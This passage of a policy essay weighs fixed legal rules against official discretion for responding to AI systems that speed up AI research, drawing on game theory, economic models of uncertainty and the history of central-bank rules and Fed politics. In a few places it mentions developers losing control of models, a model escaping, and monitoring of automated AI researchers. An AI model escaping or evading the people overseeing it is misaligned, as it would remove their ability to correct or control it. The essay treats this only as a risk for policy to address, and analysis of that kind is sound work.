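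If repealing the invented law also took eight months, and the work began only once the freeze was in force, the freeze would last eight months. At the pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, that is nearly half the time it takes progress to become ten times faster. Companies could avoid this by starting early, as in the EU, where everyone knew the date two years ahead and opponents could finish before it arrived. A trigger that depends on a reported share gives less exact warning than a calendar date, but a company that watches its own share climb from 40 to 55 percent will know when to start lobbying.

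### What a rival state changes

A national law cannot stop research abroad, so halting alone is worth less if a rival carries on and causes some of the harm anyway. In the earlier example, a prepared country loses 30 by halting and avoids harm of 60. Suppose it also loses 10 by falling behind the rival. Its total loss from halting alone is then 40 plus the harm the rival causes. That is less than the 60 it would lose by not halting only if the rival causes less than 20. A unilateral commitment is therefore worth keeping while the rival is too far behind to do much damage.

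When the two countries are level, the result depends on whether one of them alone can cause the disaster. The table gives one country's losses, assuming that both are prepared and that being alone in front is worth 10.

| What the countries do | One country's research can cause the whole harm | Each country's research causes half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 30 | 30 |
| Both continue | 60 | 60 |
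| This one halts, the rival continues | 100 | 70 |
| This one continues, the rival halts | 50 | 20 |

Neither country wants to halt alone, whether one country's research can cause the whole harm or each country's research causes half. If one country's research can cause the whole harm, each prefers to halt once the other has, because it then loses 30 instead of 50. A promise to halt if the rival does is therefore credible without any law, since the country will want to keep it. If each causes half the harm, a country whose rival has halted loses less by carrying on (20 instead of 30), so the promise is not credible.

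A binding law could change that if it required one country to halt when, and only when, the other halts. The rival would then be choosing between both halting and both continuing, and it prefers that both halt. An unconditional law to halt would instead lead the rival to continue, since it would lose 20 while the first country lost 70.

These results depend on how much each government values the lead. If the lead is worth more than 30, a country will want to continue after its rival halts, even if continuing could cause the full harm. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he would value the lead highly.

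A condition about rivals has no force if nobody can show that it holds. Anthropic's new policy promises to delay development if the company has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor can show it has contained catastrophic risk. The company judges both conditions itself and admits that it will often lack the information to do so. One careless or secretive competitor would release it from the second promise. A law could reverse the burden of proof, so that the halt applies unless an independent body finds that a rival is continuing development. This would be harder to evade, but if the body failed to detect a rival's work, the country would be halted alone.

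A US law that applied only if China held back would have no agreed limit to check China against, because the two countries have agreed on little so far. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*). After meeting Xi Jinping again in November, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, finds little more detail in China's own record of the meeting. That month the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

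### The price of rigidity

Whether a commitment does more good than harm depends on two kinds of error. A fixed response will be wrong when circumstances differ from what its drafters expected. An official can adjust to circumstances, but political pressure may distort the decision. Suppose the loss equals the square of the error. Let v be how far the right response typically varies from the one fixed in law, m the average push from political pressure, and s the typical variation around that average. The expected loss is then v² under the rule and m² + s² under discretion.

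If pressure always weakens the response by 3 units, m is 3, s is 0 and the loss under discretion is 9. If pressure is equally likely to weaken or strengthen the response by 3, m is 0, s is 3 and the loss is again 9. In both cases the rule is better if v is below 3. So a government can have a reason to bind itself without knowing whether it will do too little or too much. But a law that sets only a minimum doesn't stop pressure from making the response too strong.

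The calculation leaves out a benefit that favours the rule, which is that companies will prepare if they believe the law. It also leaves out the chance that they will not believe it, which the retreats in Brussels and at Anthropic have probably increased. Rivalry raises v, because the right response to an acceleration at home depends on what is happening abroad. A condition about the rival's conduct can lower v again, but whoever judges whether the rival has met it will be under the same pressure to let the research continue.

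## Uncertainty about the right remedy as a reason for discretion

A government could be certain that AI self-acceleration had begun and still not know what to do about it. Better measurement can settle whether AI research is speeding up, though for now the evidence conflicts. IFP notes that Anthropic's recent models are on a higher trend on the company's own benchmarks, while independent benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. But even perfect measurement would not show whether freezing computing power would make anyone safer. That depends on how companies and rival states would react, and no government has tried such a freeze.

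A government that is unsure which remedy is right has a reason to leave its response open, even if the trigger for that response never gives a false alarm. Uncertainty about whether acceleration is happening is a separate problem, and a reason to choose the trigger carefully.

### How a remedy could backfire

IFP describes three dangers of automated AI research: models could gain offensive abilities, for instance in biology, faster than anyone can build defences; developers could lose control of their models; and one company could gain too much power. A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse.

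| Remedy | What it could achieve | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Halting automated research | Time to test and secure existing models | Less careful developers carry on and take the lead |
| Capping the speed of progress | Time for defenders and regulators to adapt | The company that measures its progress most honestly reaches the cap first |
| Moving computing power to safety work | Better monitoring and control | Some safety research also makes models more capable, and companies may relabel ordinary research |
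| Isolating the most advanced systems | Less risk of escape or theft | The company's private models pull further ahead of those the public can use |

IFP estimates that the US leads China by about eight months, so a US halt of that length would erase the lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. IFP also estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls at least tenfold each year, so dangerous abilities would eventually spread anyway. A long halt by one country might therefore move the most dangerous research to developers with weaker safeguards without preventing it.

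The same thing can happen within a country. Under the hypothetical law with the 60 percent trigger, a company that counts its automated tasks strictly might report 62 percent and face a freeze, while a rival with the same practices that counts carelessly might report 58 percent and continue working. One of IFP's criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

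### A smaller dose when the effect is uncertain

The standard economic treatment of an unreliable remedy comes from Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. In a version adapted to AI, a government wants to reduce a danger by y*, and a policy of strength u reduces it by ku. The government doesn't know k exactly, only that it averages k̄ with a standard deviation of σ. If the harm from missing the target is the square of the miss, in either direction, the expected loss is

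(k̄u − y*)² + σ²u²

The first term is the average miss. The second is the harm from not knowing what the policy will do, which grows with the strength of the policy. The loss is smallest at

u = k̄y*/(k̄² + σ²)

With y* = 10 and k̄ = 1, a government that is sure of the effect chooses a strength of 10. If σ is 0.5 it should choose 8, and if σ is 1 it should choose 5. When σ is 1, a strength of 10 has an expected loss of 100, the same as doing nothing, while a strength of 5 has an expected loss of 50.

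A remedy that may backfire calls for even more caution. Suppose k is equally likely to be 3 or −1, so the policy helps on average but makes the danger worse half the time. The average of k is still 1, but σ is now 2 and the best strength falls to 2.

As the Banque de France points out, Brainard's argument concerns uncertainty about the policy's effect, not about the state of the economy. Variation in the danger that is unrelated to k adds the same amount to the loss whatever the government does, so it doesn't change the best u.

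So far the argument supports a weak response, which a legislature could write into law. It supports discretion only if officials will know more about k later. In the example where the policy may backfire, a law that fixes the strength at 2 has an expected loss of 80. An official who learned k first would apply a strength of 3.3 if k were 3 and do nothing if it were −1, for an expected loss of 50. An official who had to act before learning k could do no better than the law.

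Caution is not always right either. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), Alan Blinder, an economist who helped run the US Federal Reserve, thought Brainard's principle "extremely wise" but admitted that the result is not robust. One problem is that people anticipate caution. The Banque de France describes a model by Dupraz and colleagues in which firms expect a cautious central bank to tolerate some inflation, so they raise their prices. In the extreme case, the bank ends up doing as much as a bolder one would have, with inflation further from its target. Similarly, AI companies that expected a half-hearted freeze would have less reason to prepare for it.

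Caution is also wrong if falling short is far worse than going too far. Suppose that reducing the danger by less than 10 allows an irreversible catastrophe, while overshooting does little harm. If k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, Brainard's formula gives a strength of 8, which prevents the catastrophe only half the time. A strength of 20 always prevents it, so in this case uncertainty about k is a reason to do more.

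Starting with a mild remedy and adjusting it as the government learns would be slow compared with the pace of AI progress. By Chan and colleagues' figures, progress would become ten times faster in about 18 months, and a six-month trial would use up about a third of that time.

### Waiting for better information

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974 about building on wild land. People who wait a year can still build, but once they build they cannot restore the land. If they expect to learn more about the land's value, waiting is worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests. Economists call this extra benefit "option value".

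Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that can do AI research. Anyone could then use these numbers to run the model, and nobody could recall the copies. Publication is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a harm of 60, so publishing now is worth 20 on average. Waiting a year would reduce the possible gain to 80, but tests during that year would show which outcome to expect. The government could then allow publication only if the tests predicted a gain, so waiting would be worth 40 on average. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would be worth only 10, and publishing now would be better.

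The value of keeping options open is often a reason not to commit to a remedy, since laws are hard to undo once companies and agencies have organised around them. But letting research continue may be the irreversible choice, because a government can lift a two-month freeze, while it may be unable to recover a model that has escaped. An automatic freeze would then keep more options open than having an official wait for better evidence. A two-year freeze could be much harder to undo, because a rival might have taken the lead by then.

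Louis Kaplow's 1992 article on rules and standards examines when to decide what a law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, because its content is settled beforehand, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a judge has to decide afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules tend to be worthwhile for situations that come up often. A dangerous acceleration of AI might happen only once, which favours a standard. However, officials would then have to decide what the standard requires during the emergency, and companies would not know beforehand what to prepare for.

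### Proposals that leave the remedy open

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate it well later. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They recommend confidential reporting to government, whistleblower protection, tests of advanced models, better security against theft and new ways to hire specialists. They distrust detailed rules written early. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of the law irrelevant. They would also let an agency define which models a law covers, because thresholds fixed in statute soon go out of date.

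Winter and Bullock accept some rules. The flexible tools they suggest include conditional rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. But such a rule fixes the response in advance and leaves open only whether it begins. They also suggest requiring companies to reduce a risk without specifying how, which leaves the remedy open but lets the companies choose it.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is weakest on the power to act. They want regulators to have "appropriately flexible authorities", yet most of their concrete measures provide information and expertise. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. Governments can abuse such powers, and Winter and Bullock think the US government appeared to be doing so when it punished Anthropic for positions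 the company had taken in a contract negotiation. That worry is serious, but an agency that knew what to do and lacked the power would have to ask Congress, and they note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. They think a strong response could become "politically inevitable" once dire risks appear, but if political pressure ran against a response, even a well-prepared government might do nothing.

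Dean Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, has less confidence in officials. He points out that there were no safety standards for the most advanced models, no cybersecurity rules for their developers and no required tests for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. But he opposes imposing such standards now, because he doubts that officials could design any of them well and thinks the attempt would probably make safety worse. Advanced AI will also change which standards are possible and which are desirable.

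Ball would rather have private bodies, under federal oversight, verify that AI companies follow their own safety policies, much as auditors check company accounts. When OpenAI released a new coding model in early 2026, an advocacy group accused the company within a day of breaking California's transparency law, and no trusted institution could settle the dispute. Ball suggests that insurers could require such checks, and discloses that he has a small stake in an AI insurance startup. He admits that companies might capture the bodies that check them, or that verification might become a formality.

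Verification would be useful under any design, since an automatic trigger also depends on honestly reported figures. But whether Ball's argument justifies putting off the choice of a remedy depends on timing. Officials who cannot design a good standard in a calm year would have to design one in a crisis. They may manage it if research has shown by then what works. If the acceleration comes before that research, they will know as little as before and have less time.

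IFP would choose the direction of the response now but not its strength. Once a company crossed a threshold, officials would consider encouraging it to shift resources from the riskiest automated research to safety work, society's defences or the wider use of existing AI. IFP's examples of a threshold are an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption, or a series of incidents that together cause a set amount of harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, would plan the response beforehand, including how to move researchers and machines while keeping the companies commercially viable.

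This gives companies a better idea of what to prepare for than Winter and Bullock's proposal does. It may also be easier to agree on. IFP observes that people disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how far automation can speed up research, so concrete thresholds might allow a compromise. Sceptics could accept a threshold they expect nobody to reach. The same reasoning could help a binding law pass Congress. But because IFP's guidelines would not bind anyone, companies could still expect officials to consult the plan and then decide not to intervene.

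### A minimum response with freedom above it

A law can set a minimum or maximum for what officials do and otherwise leave them free to choose. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyzes this kind of rule for a person who wants to save but knows she will be tempted to spend. She will later learn how badly she needs the money, which nobody else can verify. If she locks it all away, she can't respond to a real need, but if she locks none away, she will spend too much. Under certain conditions, her best plan is to set a minimum amount of saving and leave herself free to save more. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. By the same reasoning, citizens should cap spending by a government that likes to spend more than they do.

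Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result for a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does. Society should legislate a maximum rate of inflation and let the bank choose any rate below it. The cap should be lower when the bank is more tempted to create surprise inflation, and the bank should have no discretion if the temptation is strong enough.

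The equivalent for an AI regulator under pressure to do too little is a minimum response. Suppose the right response is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only the regulator can find out what it is. Suppose also that political pressure makes the regulator choose a response that is too weak by a fixed amount, though never below zero. The loss is again the square of the error.

| Push towards a weaker response | Expected loss if the regulator is free | Expected loss if the law fixes the response at 5 | Expected loss with the best minimum |
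|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 2.9 (minimum of 2) |
| 4 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 (minimum of 4) |
| 5 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 (minimum of 5) |

With a push of 2 or 4, a minimum does better than either full freedom or a fixed response. With a push of 5, the regulator never chooses more than the minimum, so the law works like a fixed rule.

The minimum helps only when the regulator would otherwise do very little. With a push of 2, a regulator facing a problem that calls for a response of 3 would choose 1 without the law and must choose 2 with it. If the problem calls for 10, the regulator chooses 8 either way. A minimum therefore stops officials from ignoring a danger, but not from doing too little about a very large one.

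These results depend on conditions that may not hold for AI, including that officials know something relevant that others cannot verify. If everyone can verify it, legislators can write the right response to each case into the law. In the 2004 working paper version, Athey and colleagues say that a central bank with no special knowledge should have no discretion. An AI regulator that relied entirely on published company reports would be in much the same position, unless it could interpret them in ways that legislators had not foreseen.

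The best rule also depends on how likely different circumstances are. In Amador and colleagues' model, θ is the strength of a person's need to spend, F(θ) is the probability that her need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is its probability density. The strength of her temptation is 1 − β, where β is below 1. A simple minimum is best only if F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the level at which the minimum starts to bind. Roughly, this means that the density must not drop too steeply. If it does, it would be better to remove some of the intermediate choices as well. And if there is no upper limit to her needs and extreme ones are common enough, she should keep complete freedom, because a minimum would sometimes do great harm. Similarly, even the minimum response required by an AI law could be disastrous, for example if it gave a reckless rival the lead.

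*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two results in the original paper. It shows that a plain minimum is not always enough, because the best arrangement can include "money burning", which means deliberately making some choices wasteful so that people are less tempted by them.

Enforcement is a further difficulty. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies governments that can break a limit and suffer only a bounded penalty. Under its conditions, the best rule is still a limit backed by the largest penalty available, but a government should sometimes break it if penalties are weak and large shocks are rare. Penalties may be weak and large shocks rare under a law on AI acceleration too. Athey and colleagues also set aside "rare exotic events", in which they say everyone agrees that a central bank needs a way out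 of its rule. A dangerous acceleration of AI could well be such an event, so their result is better evidence about routine regulation than about an emergency.

The hardest condition to meet is that responses run along a single scale from weak to strong, because a halt, a cap on speed and the isolation of models differ in kind. A law that requires a minimum amount of the wrong one commits the government to doing harm. The minimum should therefore consist of measures unlikely to backfire whatever the danger turns out to be. The law could require companies to preserve their research records, admit inspectors and stop expanding automated research for 60 days, while the regulator decides whether to add anything stronger. Even a 60-day freeze carries some risk if a rival is close behind, but much less than an open-ended one.

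Legislators might prefer to require a result, such as adequate control of the models, and let officials decide how to achieve it. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, find that requiring a result from a central bank, rather than prescribing its actions, is better only if the bank's information is precise enough. Regulators know little about how a freeze would affect the danger, which is a reason to prescribe the action. The best rule in their model combines the two approaches by relaxing the limit on the bank's actions whenever the bank meets its target. The invented AI law similarly lifts the freeze once an auditor certifies that the company can monitor its automated researchers.

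### A duty to decide

A legislature that cannot agree even on a minimum response could require the regulator to make a decision without specifying what it should be, as some laws on other subjects do. Once a company met the 60 percent trigger, the regulator would have 30 days to choose a response and publish its reasons. Legislators would not have to know which remedy works, and officials could no longer keep putting off a decision.

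But the regulator could comply by deciding to do nothing, so in the example above a duty to decide amounts to a minimum of zero. With a push of 4 the expected loss is still 11.7, though having to give reasons in public might weaken the push a little. Companies would also have no particular response to prepare for, so most of the benefit of committing in advance would be lost.

Athey and colleagues suggest a stronger use of public reasons, in which a central bank without special knowledge would follow a simple rule and depart from it substantially only if it explained why. For AI, the 60-day freeze would begin automatically, and the regulator could replace it or end it early only by publishing a reasoned decision. If the regulator were slow or afraid to choose, the freeze would last the full 60 days, whereas if the regulator merely had a duty to decide, the research would continue until it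 did.

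## What monetary policy learned about rules

Central banks have tried most of these arrangements since the 1970s, from strict numerical rules to a fixed goal with free choice of means. Politicians were often pressing them for lower interest rates at the time.

### Targets for the money supply

In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), Milton Friedman proposed that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, make the money supply grow at a constant rate of 3 to 5 percent a year, whatever was happening in the economy. The idea rests on the identity MV = PY, where M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar is spent), P is the price level and Y is real output. Inflation therefore roughly equals money growth plus velocity growth minus output growth. If output grows by 3 percent a year and velocity is constant, money growth of 4 percent gives inflation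 of about 1 percent.

No large central bank adopted a constant rate of money growth, but when inflation rose in the 1970s many began to announce yearly targets for it. West Germany's Bundesbank set one for 1975, and the US Congress asked the Fed for target ranges in the same year. Britain's government followed in 1980 with a growth range of 7 to 11 percent for sterling M3, a broad measure of money.

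Velocity did not stay constant. Sterling M3 grew by well over 15 percent in the first year of the British plan, yet inflation fell from 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983. In the United States, M1 (mainly cash and checking accounts) grew by more than 15 percent during 1986, while consumer prices rose by about 2 percent. The Fed stopped targeting M1 in 1987. The Bank of Canada also gave up targeting the monetary aggregates, which its governor, Gerald Bouey, said had stopped being a reliable guide.

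Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had described the problem in 1975, writing that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Economists now call this Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, for example, the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, so banks arranged loans through channels that did not count towards the limit. When the government removed the penalty in June 1980, these loans returned to the banks' books and sterling M3 jumped, although borrowing in the economy had changed much less.

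The American case fits the law less well. Banks across the country began paying interest on checking accounts in 1981, and other interest rates then fell, so people left savings in accounts that counted as M1. That would have broken the link between M1 and inflation even if nobody had been targeting M1. An AI indicator could fail in either way. Under the invented law with the 60 percent trigger, a company could relabel its research tasks to stay below the line. Research could also change so much that the task count would be meaningless even if the company reported honestly.

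The targets had a political use that Friedman had not intended. In October 1979 the Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, announced that the Fed would control money growth more strictly and let interest rates move as far as that required. Short-term rates reached about 20 percent, unemployment rose above 10 percent, and inflation fell from over 13 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983. Many economists think the targets helped because the Fed could present the high rates as set by the market. If so, a rule based on a poor indicator can still help officials carry out an unpopular policy.

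Germany kept its money-growth targets longest and missed them about half the time. In *What Does the Bundesbank Target?*, Bernanke and Mihov (1997) found that the bank responded mainly to expected inflation and hardly at all to expected money growth. German inflation was nevertheless among the lowest in Europe. The public apparently judged the Bundesbank by inflation and by how the bank explained its misses.

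### The Taylor rule

Instead of fixing the money supply, a rule can tell the central bank how to adjust its interest rate. John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice*, suggested this formula:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here, i is the Fed's interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which output is above its normal trend. The first 2 is the desired inflation rate, and the second is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that keeps a healthy economy steady. When inflation rises by one percentage point, the formula raises the interest rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

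Inflation was 3.3 percent in the year to July 2026 on the Fed's preferred measure (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). If output was at its trend, the formula gives an interest rate of 3.3 + 0 + 0.65 + 2, or about 6 percent. The Fed's actual range after its September increase was 3.75 to 4 percent. The gap doesn't prove the Fed was wrong. Many economists think the steady rate is now nearer 1 percent than 2, which alone would lower the formula's result to about 5 percent.

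Taylor's formula closely matched what the Fed did from 1987 to 1992, except after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Fed cut rates to calm the markets. Taylor thought that departure was sensible and did not want officials to follow the formula mechanically.

The formula also needs a figure for y, the gap between output and its trend, which nobody observes directly. In *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation* (2002), Athanasios Orphanides applied the formula to the estimates that officials had in the 1970s. Those estimates put output far below trend, but later revisions showed a much smaller shortfall. With the original estimates, the formula would have prescribed roughly the low interest rates that the Fed set. So the rule might not have prevented the inflation of the 1970s, though it performs well with data that became available years later.

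Republicans in Congress tried to write the formula into law. The House passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act in November 2015 and approved a similar provision in the Financial CHOICE Act in June 2017. The Fed would have had 48 hours after a policy meeting to send Congress its own rule for setting interest rates, compare it with Taylor's formula and justify the differences. Congress's auditors would have checked whether the rule met the law's requirements, and if it didn't, the Fed's chair would have had to appear before Congress.

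The Fed could still have departed from its rule when markets changed, provided it explained why. Even so, when a House committee considered an earlier version in 2014, Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, called it a "grave mistake" to commit to a mathematical rule. The Senate never voted on either bill, but since 2017 the Fed has regularly published comparisons between its interest rate and several such rules. It has accepted some of the duty to explain, but it still chooses which rule to use and whether to follow one.

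### A cautious banker and a costly override

A government can also change who decides. In Barro and Gordon's model, people expect inflation under discretion because they know the central bank is tempted to surprise them with more. Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and leaving her free to decide. People then expect less inflation because they know she is less tempted to create it.

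The drawback of such a banker is that, when a shock such as an oil price rise cuts output, she will accept less extra inflation to soften the fall than the public would. Suppose the public's loss is π² + (y − 1)², where π is inflation and y is output relative to normal. Surprise inflation raises output point for point, and shocks typically move output by 2 points. The results depend on how much weight the banker gives to output, compared with the public's weight of 1.

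| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Share of a shock that she offsets | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 1 | One half | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | One third | 3.5 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0 | None | 5.0 |

The best central banker worries more about inflation than the public does but still cares about output. With these numbers, a central banker who cares only about inflation is worse than one who shares the public's views.

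Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, improved on this by letting the government overrule the banker but making it difficult to do so. The government might have to hold a public vote or make an embarrassing announcement. After a small shock, overruling her isn't worth the trouble, so she follows her own judgement. The government gains more from overruling her when the shock is larger, so after a large one she compromises just enough to keep it from doing so. As a result, the government never uses its power in the model. If overruling her took no trouble, the government would do it whenever it disagreed, and appointing a cautious banker would achieve nothing.

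Some countries have laws that let the government openly override the central bank. Under New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, the government could replace the goal of stable prices for up to a year at a time, but only by a published order. Canada's finance minister has been able to issue a written public directive to the central bank since 1967, but none has done so. Lohmann's model predicts that such a power will go unused, but it would also go unused if ministers and central bankers rarely disagreed by much.

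In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation from 1955 to 1988. New Zealand and Spain, with the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

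Adam Posen objected that central bank independence might not be the cause of low inflation. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argued that some societies contain powerful opponents of inflation, especially banks and other financial firms, who support an independent central bank and push it to keep inflation low. Once he allowed for the strength of this opposition, independence explained little. He later found that reducing inflation caused no less unemployment in countries with independent central banks. Under the theory, it should have caused less, because people would believe such banks more readily and adjust their wages and prices sooner.

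Britain provides some evidence on the other side. In May 1997 a new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Investors' long-term inflation expectations, judging by bond prices, soon fell by about half a percentage point. British dislike of inflation can hardly have changed in those weeks, so the legal change probably had some effect by itself. But the government that made the change also wanted it to last. Posen warns about countries where the powerful groups want the opposite of what the law requires, as AI companies and their investors may.

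### A fixed goal with free means

After money targets failed, many governments set the result they wanted and let the central bank decide how to reach it. New Zealand began in 1990 with a target of 0 to 2 percent inflation, and Canada and Britain soon followed. Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin (1997), in *Inflation Targeting*, called this "constrained discretion", the freedom to choose the means within limits or toward a goal fixed in advance. The bank can let inflation miss the target for a while after an oil shock, but it must publish forecasts and explain how inflation will return to target. In Britain, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point.

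An inflation target cannot lose its link to inflation as M1 did, because the target is inflation itself. The bank has to work out which indicators still predict inflation, but it does not break its promise if it drops one that stops working.

Inflation was low and fairly steady in these countries for most of the next thirty years, but it is less clear that the targets were responsible. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan's *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2005) compared rich countries that adopted targets with others that did not. Inflation fell in both groups. It fell further in the countries with targets, but they had started with higher inflation, and the difference disappeared once Ball and Sheridan adjusted for that.

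### The promise of September 2020

The Fed adopted a formal 2 percent inflation target in 2012 and then undershot it for most of the decade. By 2020 it worried that inflation would stay too low and that interest rates, already near zero, could not fall far enough to help. In August 2020 it announced that after a period of low inflation it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time.

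On 16 September the Fed added a trigger. It expected to keep its interest rate between 0 and 0.25 percent until three conditions held: employment had reached the highest level the Fed considered sustainable, inflation had risen to 2 percent, and inflation was on track to exceed 2 percent moderately for some time. The promise was meant to counter time inconsistency. People borrow and spend more during a slump if they expect low rates to continue after the recovery, but once the recovery comes, the central bank would rather raise rates early.

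Robert Kaplan, one of two officials who voted against the statement, wanted the Fed to keep more freedom over interest rates once recovery was under way. Consumer price inflation was above 5 percent by June 2021. The inflation conditions were soon met, but the employment condition was not, because unemployment was still almost 6 percent. The Fed first raised rates on 16 March 2022. Annual consumer price inflation had been 7.9 percent in February and turned out to be 8.5 percent in March.

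All three conditions had to hold at once, which made sense if the danger was a weak recovery. But they set no level of inflation at which the Fed would act regardless of employment. The statement did have an escape clause, which said in general terms that the Fed was prepared to adjust its policy if risks emerged. Officials were legally free to use it in the summer of 2021, or to decide that employment was already high enough.

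The promise was probably only part of the reason for the delay. Most Fed officials thought the inflation would soon pass, and much of it came from energy prices and broken supply chains. The European Central Bank did not raise rates until July 2022. Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, nevertheless conclude that the new framework contributed to the delay, because it told officials to wait for full employment and not to act against inflation in advance. In August 2025 the Fed dropped the plan to make up for low inflation, and Jerome Powell, then its chair, said there had been "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that came.

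### Political pressure in 2026

President Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell. As Warsh took over in late May 2026, Trump said he would not have picked him unless he was confident that Warsh would lower interest rates. On 16 September the Fed's policy committee voted unanimously to raise rates. Inflation had been above target for nearly six years, and a war with Iran had pushed up energy prices. Irwin notes that Trump had threatened to cut off many trade ties unless the Fed lowered rates.

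Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump backs Fed’s Warsh following rate hike* that Trump blamed Warsh's colleagues rather than Warsh, his own appointee. He called them "hostile" and "partisan", according to Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026). On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, the committee left rates unchanged. Two members dissented, including Lisa Cook, who wanted another increase. Warsh said that nobody had mentioned politics in two days of meetings. The September vote is good evidence that the committee could resist the president. The October vote is hard to interpret, because a pause to wait for more data would look the same as a pause to avoid annoying voters.

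Trump had been trying to fire Cook since August 2025, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. She denies it and argues that he wants to force rates down. By law, a Fed governor serves for 14 years unless the president removes her "for cause". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in *Trump v. Cook*, that this protection is constitutional and that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to answer the allegation. She kept her post while her lawsuit continued.

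On the same day, the Court removed this kind of protection almost everywhere else. *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that presidents may now fire such officials at will despite laws that require a reason.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far. The majority based the exception on the history of the country's first two national banks, which had also been largely independent of the president. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions.

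Even the Fed's protection is uncertain in practice. The Court did not define "cause" beyond saying that the threshold is substantial and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It added in a footnote that Trump could try again to remove Cook with proper notice, and by August the White House had told her that he was considering it, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*.

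In October, Trump set up a three-member committee, including his chief economic adviser, to question the Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook at the White House, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). In November, Cook refused to attend a hearing planned for December, and her lawyer called the committee "a façade" for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

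### What carries over to AI

Central banks make the same kind of decision repeatedly, an advantage that a response to AI self-acceleration may lack. The Fed's rate-setting committee meets eight times a year, so people can compare what it does with what it said it would do. A government, however, may decide only once whether to halt automated research.

Central banks also have an inflation goal that someone else measures. Statisticians publish the figure every month, and neither the Fed nor the firms that set prices can easily alter it. No comparable number shows whether companies still control their models, and much of the evidence about AI research comes from the companies that a freeze would hurt. So a government could not simply set a safety target and judge the regulator by the result, as it does with inflation.

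Central banks can also correct their mistakes. After its late start in 2022, the Fed raised rates by more than five percentage points in 16 months, and consumer price inflation fell from a peak of 9.1 percent to about 3 percent. Many people lost purchasing power in the meantime, and inflation still hasn't settled at 2 percent, but the economy survived the error. At the pace that Chan and colleagues calculate for AI, a response that took as long to work might come too late.

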